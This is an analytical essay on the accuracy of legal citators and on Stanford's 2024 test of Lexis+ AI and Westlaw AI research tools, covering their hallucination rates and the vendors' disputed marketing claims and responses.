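Disagreement between citators does not show which is right, because one may have flagged negative treatment where there was none. Hellyer read the opinions himself to determine which was right. He found that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about one-third of the negative relationships, and BCite more than two-thirds.

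Most negative treatment is milder than overruling, so these figures do not mean that a third of overruled cases lack a warning. In a subset of 239 relationships that other researchers later took from Hellyer's data, "distinguished" was an acceptable label for 132 and "overruled" for only six. In another 18, the citing opinion recognised that some other court had overruled the case. A case may also have several negative relationships, so it can show the right colour even if the citator missed one of them. Many of the relationships that citators omitted altogether involved unpublished opinions, which Hellyer accepted might matter less to lawyers.

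He also found errors that are hard to excuse. The US Supreme Court later overruled four of the cases in his sample. Each citator mislabelled at least one of the relevant relationships, and one failed to label three of the four as overruled. Hellyer also found that a wrong label in these cases led to wrong labels on other citing relationships, so one early mistake can mislead lawyers who look up different cases. Flags may now affect AI tools too, since one product in the Stanford test appeared to hide citations to flagged cases.

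The sampling makes the citators look better than they are in one respect, because it leaves out any negative treatment that all three missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample contains 300 negative relationships and a citator gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 33%. If all three citators missed another 60, its true rate would be 160 out of 360, or 44%. A weaker citator with 200 errors would go from 67% to 72%. The ranking would stay the same, because the added misses count against all three. There are probably some such misses, because an opinion that rejects a case in unusual words is hard for any editor or program to catch.

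The sample also came from one court in one month. Hellyer gave all three vendors his results before publication, and his article describes and answers some of their criticisms, so readers have more to judge by than they would with an advertisement. He offered his data to anyone who asked.

### Two decades of tests

KeyCite had been competing with Shepard's for 21 years when Hellyer's study appeared. The earlier studies addressed different questions, so they don't provide a comparable error rate from 1997 that would show whether the competition had improved accuracy.

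The first of these tests, by the Yale librarian Fred Shapiro in 1998, mainly compared how many citing references Shepard's and KeyCite each found, as LLRX reported at the time. More references help a researcher, but they do not show whether the labels are correct. William Taylor's 2000 comparison examined completeness, speed and accuracy, which he defined as whether a citator identified every opinion that had a negative effect on the cited case. Kirschenfeld groups him with other early testers who concluded that each service had strengths and weaknesses and that careful researchers should use both. Staff of both publishers wrote replies to Taylor.

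In 2003, Wolf and Wishart showed with a few examples that the citators' method left a gap. They did not try to measure an error rate or find out how often the gap would mislead lawyers.

Mart (2013), in *The Case for Curation*, studied another function of both services, which lets a lawyer start from one of a decision's headnotes and list the later cases on the same point. Mart compared the results for matching headnotes in 90 important federal and state cases. The two services' lists did not overlap much, and neither service found all the relevant cases, so a lawyer who used only one would have missed useful material. Mart did not test the labels for negative treatment.

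Kirschenfeld tested labels on a very small scale. He started with 116 cases to which KeyCite had given yellow flags for treatment in unrelated lawsuits. In 31 of them, Shepard's and KeyCite ranked the same later opinion as the most negative. They gave it the same or nearly the same label in 14 of the 31. Kirschenfeld judged the labels in the other 17 and found Shepard's accurate in 11, KeyCite's in 9, and neither in 2. In another 19 cases, he checked Shepard's labels against its published definitions and approved 14. He could not do the same for KeyCite, which did not define its phrases.

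As Kirschenfeld acknowledges, his sample is far too small to establish which citator is better. It also includes only 17 cases that the services labeled differently, leaving out the easier ones on which they agreed. His data came from Fastcase, a rival research company where he had worked one summer, and the article won a student prize that LexisNexis co-sponsored.

His individual findings are more informative than the totals. In *Brandenburger v. Thompson* (1974), a federal appeals court accepted a theory under which people who sued to enforce important public policies could recover their lawyers' fees. The US Supreme Court then rejected that theory, and in 1975 a trial court noted the rejection and listed *Brandenburger* among the decisions that had relied on the theory. Shepard's labeled the trial court's treatment of *Brandenburger* "questioned by", which covers doubts caused by a later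 overruling. KeyCite labeled it "disagreed with by". A lawyer who saw only KeyCite's label might think that one trial judge had a different opinion, when the Supreme Court had removed the rule. For *Reed v. Reed*, Shepard's correctly showed a red symbol and "overruled in part by", while KeyCite showed no flag and the phrase "declined to follow by".

Even if these studies had used the same method, Hellyer's sample would make it hard to tell whether accuracy had improved. His 73 cases dated from 1984, so some of the opinions citing them were older than KeyCite. An editor's error in handling one of those opinions could be decades old, and the overall error rate combines old work with recent work. Separating the errors by the date of the citing opinion would give a better indication of whether editors had become more accurate.

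The available evidence cannot show whether competition reduced labelling errors. After two decades of competition between well-funded publishers, both leading products still had many errors that one librarian could find by reading the opinions. Unless a firm pays for both services and compares them case by case, it might not notice a missing warning, because the case looks the same as one that needs no warning.

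### What LexisNexis counts

LexisNexis compares the services case by case and has advertised the results for years. LexisNexis' *3x More Analysis with Shepard's* describes an early comparison. In January and February 2020, the company's researchers ran two searches on Westlaw, one for breach of contract and one for employment, and recorded the symbols on the first 1,000 cases. KeyCite had flagged 27.2% of them and Shepard's 94.4%. The company summarised this as "3x more thorough, 3x more accurate, 3x more confident."

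The percentages measure how many cases had a symbol, not whether the symbols were correct, so a citator that put a blue mark on every case regardless of the case's content would score 100%.

LexisNexis' *Study Confirms Shepard's Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite* (2025) makes a more careful claim, about the amount of "analysis" each service provides. The researchers searched for insurance and construction cases from 2003 to 2023 and took the first 1,000 available on both services. Shepard's provided analysis for 96.2% of them and KeyCite for 17.9%. A similar comparison, LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026), used cases on the admissibility of evidence and found Shepard's symbols on 98.7% of them and KeyCite symbols on 22.7%.

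Most of the difference comes from Shepard's green and blue symbols, which have no KeyCite equivalent. Counting only red, orange and yellow symbols gives a much closer result.

| Share of 1,000 cases | Shepard's, 2025 | KeyCite, 2025 | Shepard's, 2026 | KeyCite, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any symbol | 96.2% | 17.9% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| Any negative symbol | 20.0% | 17.9% | 26.6% | 22.7% |
| Red ("no longer good law") | 3.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

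In 2025, negative symbols accounted for only 2.1 of the 78.3 percentage points separating the services. The extra symbols have some use, since a lawyer may want to know that later courts have followed a case, and a green mark saves opening the full report. They make Shepard's more informative in that respect, but not necessarily more accurate.

The red symbols are the closest these comparisons come to the question in the slogan, and on that measure the services look almost equal, as LexisNexis acknowledges in its 2026 article. Shepard's gave red symbols to 26 cases in 2026 and KeyCite to 24, but these totals don't show how many of the cases were the same. In 2025 KeyCite marked three more cases as bad law than Shepard's did. Either KeyCite raised false alarms or Shepard's missed something, and LexisNexis could have found out which by reading the opinions.

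LexisNexis did publish one claim about correctness. Hay writes that the company's April 2024 research found 114 cases in which KeyCite was inaccurate and Shepard's accurate, especially where the treatment called for legal judgement. Hay does not list the cases, explain who decided which label was correct, or report how many cases were examined or how often KeyCite was right and Shepard's wrong. Hay also says that the annual study helps LexisNexis find areas where Shepard's needs improvement, so the rivalry may well lead the company to correct Shepard's privately. But customers learn only about KeyCite's errors, much as Milgrom's model of selective disclosure would predict when buyers can take in only a few facts.

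A fairer version of the study would cost a large publisher little. LexisNexis could take the cases on which the two services disagree, remove the vendors' names, pay outside lawyers to read the opinions, and publish every result. It already finds 1,000 common cases each year.

### Labels as judgement, and automated citators

Publishers have a reasonable defence against some of the error counts. A treatment label is partly an editorial judgement, and two competent lawyers can choose different ones. One court wrote that the rule from *In re Matthews* led to "unintended and inequitable results" and declined to follow it. An editor could fairly label that treatment either "criticized" or "not followed".

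Hellyer allowed for this by accepting more than one label where several were reasonable and by marking relationships as ambiguous if experts could disagree about them. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reused his data without the ambiguous relationships, which left 329 of the original 357. Judgement therefore explains part of the disagreement between citators, but it is a poor explanation for calling a case "distinguished" after the Supreme Court has overruled it. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the advertising, because a lawyer cannot consult one citator and "be sure" if its labels are opinions on which experts differ.

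Demir and Canbaz tested whether language models could choose the labels. They obtained the full text of the later opinion for 239 of Hellyer's relationships and asked four models to classify the treatment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad categories, at 79.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did best with the detailed labels that citators use, at 67.7%.

Those scores partly reflect the mix of cases. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65% on the broad categories, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 relationships. Always answering "distinguished" would have scored 55% on the detailed ones. The most serious category, and the one a lawyer most needs to know about, covers relationships where a court had invalidated the earlier case or recognised that another court had. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 21 of these 30 relationships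 (70%) and missed nine.

Some of the models' errors would be familiar to a human editor. For example, when a court corrected a party's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler*, the model concluded that the court had limited *Kail* itself. Demir and Canbaz also proposed scoring errors by severity, so that treating an overruled case as neutral counts as a worse error than confusing "criticized" with "questioned". Hellyer's combined rate for missed and mislabelled relationships would be more useful to lawyers if weighted this way.

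The models' 67.7% can't be compared directly with the two-thirds that Shepard's and KeyCite got right, because the tasks were different. The models received relationships that a commercial citator had already found, so they could not miss one entirely. Demir and Canbaz also describe the models' input inconsistently, as selected paragraphs in one place and as the whole opinion in another. Selecting the paragraphs would have made the task much easier. On the other hand, these were general-purpose models from 2025 with no special training for the task, and a vendor could now build on stronger ones.

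Several companies have tried to build citators that compete with Shepard's and KeyCite. LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) reported the launch of two, and the one from the start-up Paxton AI was supposed to overcome the failings of the established products. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) also lists Descrybe and Midpage. The product manager who led the development of Filevine's citator cited Hellyer's study to show that the two leading services routinely disagree. Midpage's *Future Citators* uses his error rate as the basis for the headline "Right 66% Of The Time?"

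The argument for competition predicts this kind of pressure from rivals, although here it came from newcomers and depended on a librarian's work. Shepard's and KeyCite had such similar error rates that neither could gain much by advertising Hellyer's results against the other. A newcomer has no reputation to lose from publicity about citator errors. But Hellyer tested none of the newer products, so his results are no evidence that they make fewer mistakes.

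## The Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw AI research tools

A citator flags a case, but the lawyer still has to read it and work out the rule. In late 2023 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters began selling tools designed to do that work too, by answering questions in full sentences with citations to their databases. Lawyers already knew that ChatGPT could invent cases, and the vendors' launch claims were largely about why their own products would not.

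### What the vendors promised

Casetext, a smaller research company, launched its CoCounsel assistant on 1 March 2023. Its chief executive, Jake Heller, said that guard rails kept the product from "hallucinating", by which he meant returning false positives, according to Legal IT Insider's *Casetext unveils AI legal assistant*. Casetext wrote in *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys* that its engineers had instructed the system to answer only from passages in the company's databases, "leaving no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". The same article describes an alert system that screened answers for inaccuracies, though there would have been few to find if the first claim were true. Casetext reported that it spent more than 4,000 hours and used about 30,000 legal questions to prepare the product, but it did not report how many of the answers were wrong.

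When LexisNexis first offered Lexis+ AI to a few large firms, an executive called the risk of hallucination minimal, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Enters the Generative AI Fray*. LexisNexis released the product to all American customers on 25 October 2023. In its press release, LexisNexis (2023) promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", but said of the rest of the answer only that the product "minimizes the risk of invented content". Serena Wellen, a LexisNexis vice president, later raised the promise about citations to "100%" in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* and contrasted it with what other vendors offered. Wellen also wrote that no generative AI tool could be 100% accurate. The British version of the article, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, omits "hallucination-free" from the title.

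Thomson Reuters had agreed to buy Casetext for $650 million that summer. On 15 November 2023, three weeks after the Lexis+ AI release, it launched AI-Assisted Research, a new feature of Westlaw. In Thomson Reuters' *Introducing AI-Assisted Research* (2023), the product manager Erik Lindberg defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". He said the company avoided them by relying on Westlaw's content, and he told lawyers to check the sources. At the launch briefing, described in LawNext's *Major Thomson Reuters News* (2023), Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, called hallucination-free "a relatively low bar" because an answer could contain nothing invented and still be wrong. The product's welcome page warned of occasional inaccuracies. But in February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said in an interview for LawNext's *Thomson Reuters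 AI Strategy for Legal* (2024) that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

These promises relied on different meanings of "hallucination." Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that LexisNexis's promise held only if the word meant a link to a document that does not exist. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while Lindberg's definition included any false answer. A buyer comparing the advertisements could easily have thought the companies were promising the same thing.

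None of the three vendors had published clear evidence for its claims, according to Magesh and colleagues. Wellen did write that Lexis+ AI answered twice as fast as its Westlaw competitor, a claim customers could check by timing both tools.

### A real case and an imaginary judge

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision from a federal trial court in Virginia. The case is real, so a lawyer who looked it up would have found it. But Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, and the answer itself implied that a third judge, Ellis, had written it. The decision was not notable either, since it was unpublished and only one later case outside the same lawsuit had cited it.

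The search step probably looked for text resembling the question. The order is about 900 words long and contains the word "judge" nine times, and the plaintiff's name was William Luther. Because the judge in the question never existed, the search returned the most similar text it could find, and the language model based its answer on that.

LexisNexis had kept its promise on the narrowest reading, because the citation was real. Magesh and colleagues objected that, under that reading, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in reply to every question and still be "hallucination-free". They also mention a user's early 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025, which suggests the product sometimes failed to meet even this standard.

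LexisNexis also said that it checked every citation against Shepard's. This check has the same weakness that Wolf and Wishart found in citators two decades earlier. In a trial run, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI when courts apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws. That standard came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Lexis+ AI presented it as current law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a decision that describes *Casey*. *Reynolds* was still good law and had a positive Shepard's symbol, which could have made a lawyer more confident in the wrong answer. To find the mistake, the lawyer would have had to read *Reynolds*, notice that it relied on *Casey*, and check *Casey* as well.

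### How the researchers tested the tools

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. AI-Assisted Research searches the cases, statutes and regulations in Westlaw. Ask Practical Law AI searches only a collection of practice guides and similar articles by Thomson Reuters lawyers, and the company disputed the tool's use in the study. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, without access to any database. The researchers declared no conflicts of interest, but disclosed that one of the six, Christopher Manning, advises companies that work with language models.

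The Stanford researchers publicly registered their study and its 202 questions on 22 March 2024. Without this step, critics could have suspected them of writing more questions and keeping the ones that the tools got wrong. They reworded 15 questions afterwards, mainly to correct mistakes or improve clarity. Leaving out these questions lowers the hallucination rates by one to four percentage points.

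The largest group, 80 general research questions, included bar exam problems, requests to state a settled rule, and questions about how one Supreme Court case had treated another. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or the date, such as whether the Sixth Circuit requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. A further 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels. The remaining 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote a particular opinion.

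The team pasted each question into a new conversation. They ran the questions on Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 April 2024. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research and granted access only after the team had released its first results, so the team ran the questions on that tool between 23 and 27 May.

The researchers first checked whether each answer was correct, meaning true and relevant to the question. If it was, they checked whether it was grounded, meaning that its main statements cited legal sources that applied and supported them. They illustrated this scoring with the question "Does the Constitution protect a right to same sex marriage?"

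| Sample answer | Label | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognised the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| A statement that the tool cannot answer | Refusal | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Hallucinated |

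Under the study's scoring, a single false statement made the whole answer incorrect, even if it hardly mattered to the question. But an answer that left out something relevant still counted as correct if everything in it was true, so the study missed many of the omissions that are hardest for a lawyer to notice. Its hallucination rates may therefore overstate the problem for someone who can tolerate small errors and understate it for someone who needs to know every exception to a rule.

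Three people scored the answers by hand. A fourth then scored a random sample of 48 without seeing the earlier scores, using only the written instructions, and gave the same final score in 41 cases (85.4%). Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since there were only three possible scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.77, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Lawyers can disagree about whether a source supports a statement, but the scores matched closely enough that such disagreement is unlikely to explain the main results.

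### The results

The results are out of date because the vendors have since replaced or overhauled the products. LexisNexis released a second-generation version of its tool after the team finished testing the first in April 2024. Thomson Reuters introduced a successor called Deep Research in 2025, which Legal Reader's *Thomson Reuters Is Changing Legal Research Forever* (2025) describes. Its chief executive was promoting CoCounsel and Westlaw Advantage by August 2026, according to Artificial Lawyer's *TR CEO Steve Hasker on Thomson 1.0* (2026). A 2026 test of state law surveys gives more recent figures for the publishers' tools. The 2024 rates are still useful for judging the companies' launch claims, which were about the versions tested.

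| Tool (202 questions each) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

These percentages come from the counts in the article's appendix. The article reports Westlaw's accuracy as both 41% and 42%, and Ask Practical Law AI's responses as 19% accurate and 62% incomplete. The differences are too small to matter.

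All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so the vendors were right that a legal database helps. But none came close to a hallucination rate of "nearly zero". Lexis+ AI clearly outperformed the Thomson Reuters products, but customers could not have learned this from either company's advertising.

The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to which tool is best. Ask Practical Law AI had the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it gave no complete answer to more than 60% of the questions. Magesh and colleagues did not find its complete answers, or those of the Westlaw tool, significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. GPT-4 also answered more questions accurately overall than either tool, although it had no documents to search. The researchers had told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it answer some questions it would otherwise have declined.

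The detailed counts suggest that a database helped most when a recent court ruling had changed the answer. On 11 such questions, GPT-4 hallucinated 9 times, the Westlaw tool 6 times and Lexis+ AI 3 times. On 20 questions about settled rules, which a general model could have learned in training, GPT-4 hallucinated once, the Westlaw tool 9 times and Lexis+ AI not at all. The groups are too small for precise rates, but a lawyer might well have assumed that a Westlaw product was safe for such basic questions.

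The tools also did badly on work that citators already do. The researchers took 20 pairs of Supreme Court cases from Shepard's data and asked each tool how the later case had treated the earlier one. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 8, GPT-4 on 4, the Westlaw tool on 2 and Ask Practical Law AI on none. Lexis+ AI gave wrong or incomplete answers on the other 12, even though LexisNexis had spent decades labeling how later cases treat earlier ones.

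Thomson Reuters could fairly object to some of the questions. When it launched Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, it listed types of question that the tool did not support, including questions about particular documents. The 20 treatment questions and the 30 requests for simple facts are arguably of that type, and the tool gave incomplete answers to 36 of them. Without those 50 questions, its accuracy rises from 42% to 53%. But its hallucination rate also rises, from 33% to 37%, so the unsupported questions do not explain its false statements.

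### How much longer answers matter

The Westlaw tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words when it did not refuse, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Because one false statement was enough to fail an answer, a longer answer had more chances to fail.

A rough calculation suggests that answer length could explain a little under half of the gap between Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool. Excluding incomplete answers, 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of the Westlaw tool's. If errors are independent of each other and equally likely in every stretch of text, about 31% of Lexis+ AI's answers would have contained a hallucination had they been 350 words long. Length cannot explain the result for Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers and had a rate of 46%.

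A long answer also takes a lawyer more time to verify, even if it is correct, because the lawyer has to check every statement and citation. In a product demonstration, however, a long answer with many footnotes may look more thorough than a short one.

### What caused the errors

The vendors did not show exactly which passages their systems gave the language model, but each tool listed the documents it had found. Magesh and colleagues compared these lists with the answers and could often work out what had probably gone wrong. A hallucination could have more than one cause, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

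| Share of each tool's hallucinations involving | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval means the search missed the most relevant sources. For example, Lexis+ AI relied on a definition of "moral turpitude" when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", an unrelated term that concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. Inapplicable authority means a source that comes from the wrong court or jurisdiction, concerns the wrong statute, or is no longer good law. Lexis+ AI, for instance, answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about deadlines in the tax court.

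In a reasoning error, the model had useful documents but misread them. *Bragg v. Linden Research* concerned the online game Second Life, whose owner had announced that it would recognise players' rights in the digital content they created. The court's opinion mentioned this announcement, and the Westlaw tool reported it as the court's ruling. Other Westlaw answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided. According to one, Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. The Nebraska court had not cited that decision.

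Most lawyers would recognise the Nebraska error at once. The *Bragg* error is much harder to detect, because the citation is correct and the words it refers to are in the opinion. A lawyer has to read the passage closely enough to see who is speaking.

These figures partly support one of Thomson Reuters's selling points. The company argued at launch that its search technology and its editors' headnotes and classification would produce better answers than its competitors' tools. Lindberg said that its editors had spent nearly 150 years preparing the company for generative AI. Poor retrieval contributed to about 13 of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, compared with about 16 for Lexis+ AI. But reasoning errors contributed to about 40 of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, and good headnotes could not prevent errors that occurred when the model misread the search results. The editorial work that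 had distinguished Westlaw for a century was no longer enough to make the final product more accurate.

The tools did fairly well at correcting users' mistakes. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool each gave accurate answers to 16 of the 22 questions with false premises. GPT-4 answered 20 accurately, and it correctly handled both questions about Judge Wilgarten, which Lexis+ AI got wrong.

### Missing citations to overruled cases

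The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues gave an example involving the equity clean-up doctrine, under which a court that has taken a case for one kind of remedy may also decide related claims. The tool explained and cited the general rule correctly, then added an exception without a citation. The wording of the exception appeared in a Missouri appeals court decision listed in the search results further down the page. The Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on this point.

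The researchers suspected that the tool wrote its text first and then added citations, leaving out any case with a red KeyCite flag. They could only infer this process from the answers, because Thomson Reuters had published little about how the system worked. In their scored sample, the tool never cited a red-flagged case, although it sometimes discussed such cases.

Keeping bad law out of the citations makes sense, but if the researchers were right, the filter worked at the wrong stage. It removed the citation to the overruled case and left the overruled rule in the answer. KeyCite had correctly flagged the Missouri decision, so a lawyer who saw the citation would have seen the red flag and known to be careful. With that citation gone, the answer looked more reliable because none of the remaining cases had a red flag, and the statement most likely to be wrong was the hardest to check.

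### What the test could not measure

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions to find out whether RAG had solved hallucination, as the vendors implied. They also argued that lawyers need research tools most when the law is unsettled or changing. Their test was well suited to that purpose, but it was not designed to estimate how often the tools hallucinated in everyday use, and they warned against reading the results that way.

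The error rate in everyday use could have been higher or lower than in the test, depending on what lawyers asked. Lexis+ AI had a perfect score on the 20 questions about settled rules, so a subscriber who mostly looked up such rules might rarely have seen an error. A subscriber who mostly asked how one Supreme Court case had treated another would have seen many. To calculate a typical rate, researchers would need a representative sample of real questions, and only the vendors had the records to draw one from. A vendor that believed the test was unfairly hard could have drawn such a sample and paid outside lawyers to score the answers.

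The results also describe the products only as they were during the study. The researchers noticed that the answers, especially those from Lexis+ AI, changed while they were working, and they could not tell whether LexisNexis had improved its own system or its language model supplier had changed the model. The same question can also produce different answers on different occasions. The team kept a random half of its data private for future tests, because a vendor that saw the published questions could correct those answers without improving the rest.

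Magesh and colleagues thought the products could be valuable for starting research despite their errors, and that even an overruled case might point a lawyer towards the right line of decisions. They did not measure how much time the tools saved, or how many of the errors a practising lawyer would have caught before relying on the answer.

The test was small because LexisNexis's terms of use prohibited automated queries and scoring required people who could read the cited cases. The study covers only the two largest publishers because start-ups such as Harvey made their products even harder for outsiders to obtain. An ordinary law firm could have run a similar test on the products it subscribed to, but it would have had to write the questions and check hundreds of answers by hand. If it had published the results, its competitors could have used them for free.

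## How LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters answered the Stanford test

The Stanford researchers published their first results on 23 May 2024, before they had finished testing Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both replied within days, and each argued that the results understated its product's quality. LexisNexis also began advertising how badly Thomson Reuters had done.

### The dispute over access

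The first version of the paper compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of the researchers, told LawNext that the team had asked three times for access to AI-Assisted Research without getting it. Thomson Reuters was selling that tool to law firms but had not released it generally for teaching and research. LexisNexis had opened Lexis+ AI to all law faculty and students that February.

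Emily Colbert, who manages Practical Law, objected in a post for Thomson Reuters that the researchers had used the wrong product. She wrote that the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions its guides did not cover. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker made the same objection and tried one of the paper's examples, "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?", on the Westlaw tool. It correctly answered that she had not dissented. According to Stanford HAI, Ask Practical Law AI had attributed the supposed dissent to her views on international copyright. This was only one question, from a trial run that did not count towards the scores.

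The objection was fair about the comparison with Lexis+ AI, and it explains why Ask Practical Law AI declined so many questions, but not why some of its answers contradicted the guides. On abortion restrictions, the tool applied the overruled "undue burden" standard and cited three Practical Law articles, all of which discussed the overruling. On lawsuits over misconduct by federal officers, it stated a condition that the article it cited expressly rejected.

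The two sides disagree about when Thomson Reuters granted access. Colbert wrote that the company did so in the days before publication, after the researchers offered it an early look at the paper. Magesh and colleagues say it did so after they first released their results. On either account, the company acted only when an unfavourable study was out or about to appear. In Grossman's theory, buyers would have treated the earlier refusals as a bad sign, but few buyers can have known about them until the researchers made them public.

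Colbert was confident that a follow-up study would be positive. The Stanford team published it on 30 May (Artificial Lawyer, *Stanford HAI Tests Westlaw, But The GenAI Results Look Worse!*, 2024). The Westlaw tool was accurate 42% of the time, about twice the rate of Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) concluded that the product "did not fare well".

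### Thomson Reuters's 90% figure

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied in June in a post for Thomson Reuters. He wrote that the company's internal tests showed an accuracy rate of "approximately 90%" based on how customers used the tool. The company had tested it on hundreds of real research questions, before and after its release. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn thought the Stanford study found a higher error rate partly because it included types of question that the company rarely or never saw. He conceded that the company could explain the limitations more explicitly in its products.

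In some ways this method was better than Stanford's. Customers' own questions reflect everyday use better than questions chosen to be difficult, and Magesh and colleagues had said their rate was not an estimate for ordinary use. Two people graded every answer, whereas the Stanford team had a second person score only a sample of 48.

But Thomson Reuters also measured something different from Stanford. In Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), a written Q&A, the company said it considered how helpful an answer was overall and how much harm an inaccuracy could do. It added that inaccuracies often appeared alongside the right answer. Stanford counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement.

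More lenient grading could explain the whole gap only if it was very lenient. Stanford scored 85 of the Westlaw tool's 202 answers as accurate, 51 as incomplete and 66 as hallucinated. Counting the incomplete answers as accurate would raise the tool's score to 67%. To reach 90%, a grader would also have to pass 46 of the hallucinated answers. The mix of questions therefore probably accounts for some of the gap, although leaving out the 50 questions that the tool arguably did not support raises its Stanford score only to 53%.

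Thomson Reuters could have settled much of this by publishing its results. When Artificial Lawyer asked whether it would publish its tests, the company said it was committed to transparency and was exploring a consortium to develop industry benchmarks. It does not appear to have released the questions, answers or grades behind the 90% figure. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Magesh and colleagues still wrote that legal AI tools "report no benchmarking results at all". They had put half of their own questions online, with the tools' answers and the scores.

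According to Dahn, customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions to the tool by August 2024. Even if the 90% figure is right, about 150,000 of the answers would have been inaccurate. The harm would depend on how serious the mistakes were and how many of them lawyers caught, but Thomson Reuters gave no figures for either.

### How LexisNexis used the study

LexisNexis also disputed the rate for its product. Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer, said that the researchers had never contacted the company and that its own analysis suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination". LexisNexis did not publish that analysis either. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, Pfeifer also said that a new version, released in late April, addressed many of the problems.

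LexisNexis used the study in its marketing. On 1 June it published *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), whose full title adds that it did so at "more than three times" the rate of the Thomson Reuters product, meaning Ask Practical Law AI. The revised study, released two days earlier, showed that Lexis+ AI was accurate about one and a half times as often as Westlaw's main research tool. LexisNexis may have written the post before the revision came out. It could have used the new results instead, since they showed that Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

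Competition helped here because LexisNexis, with its large marketing budget, told lawyers about an independent test they might otherwise have missed. But LexisNexis chose the most flattering comparison, and a reader who relied on the headline would have overestimated its lead over Westlaw.

In the same post, LexisNexis wrote that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Pfeifer explained that a link let users open the source, and that a missing link meant LexisNexis could not validate the citation. Customers could check whether LexisNexis kept this promise, but it did not cover answers that cited real cases that failed to support them.

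Lambert, who had defended Westlaw over which product Stanford tested, thought both publishers had promised too much. He told Artificial Lawyer that they could no longer use "it's going to get better" as an excuse.

### Dahn's argument about harm

When Dahn said in February 2024 that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", he seemed to mean only made-up cases and statutes. By August he wanted to stop using the word. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that "errors" was a better term, because customers would be at least as concerned about a real case that was wrong for their question. That brought him close to Stanford's definition, but he thought that a single error rate said little about harm. He divided the errors into three classes:

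| Type of error | Dahn's view of the risk |
|---|---|
| Wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer | Low, because a lawyer who reads the source will notice |
| Wrong statement in an otherwise correct answer | Low, because the answer often contradicts itself |
| Entirely wrong answer | Higher, because reading the cited sources does not always expose it, but rare |

Separating errors by severity makes sense, and the Stanford scoring did not do so. But Dahn's second class of errors is less safe than he suggests. The Westlaw tool's answer about equity clean-up included an outdated exception with no citation to check. Most legal rules have exceptions, so this one would not have looked like a contradiction.

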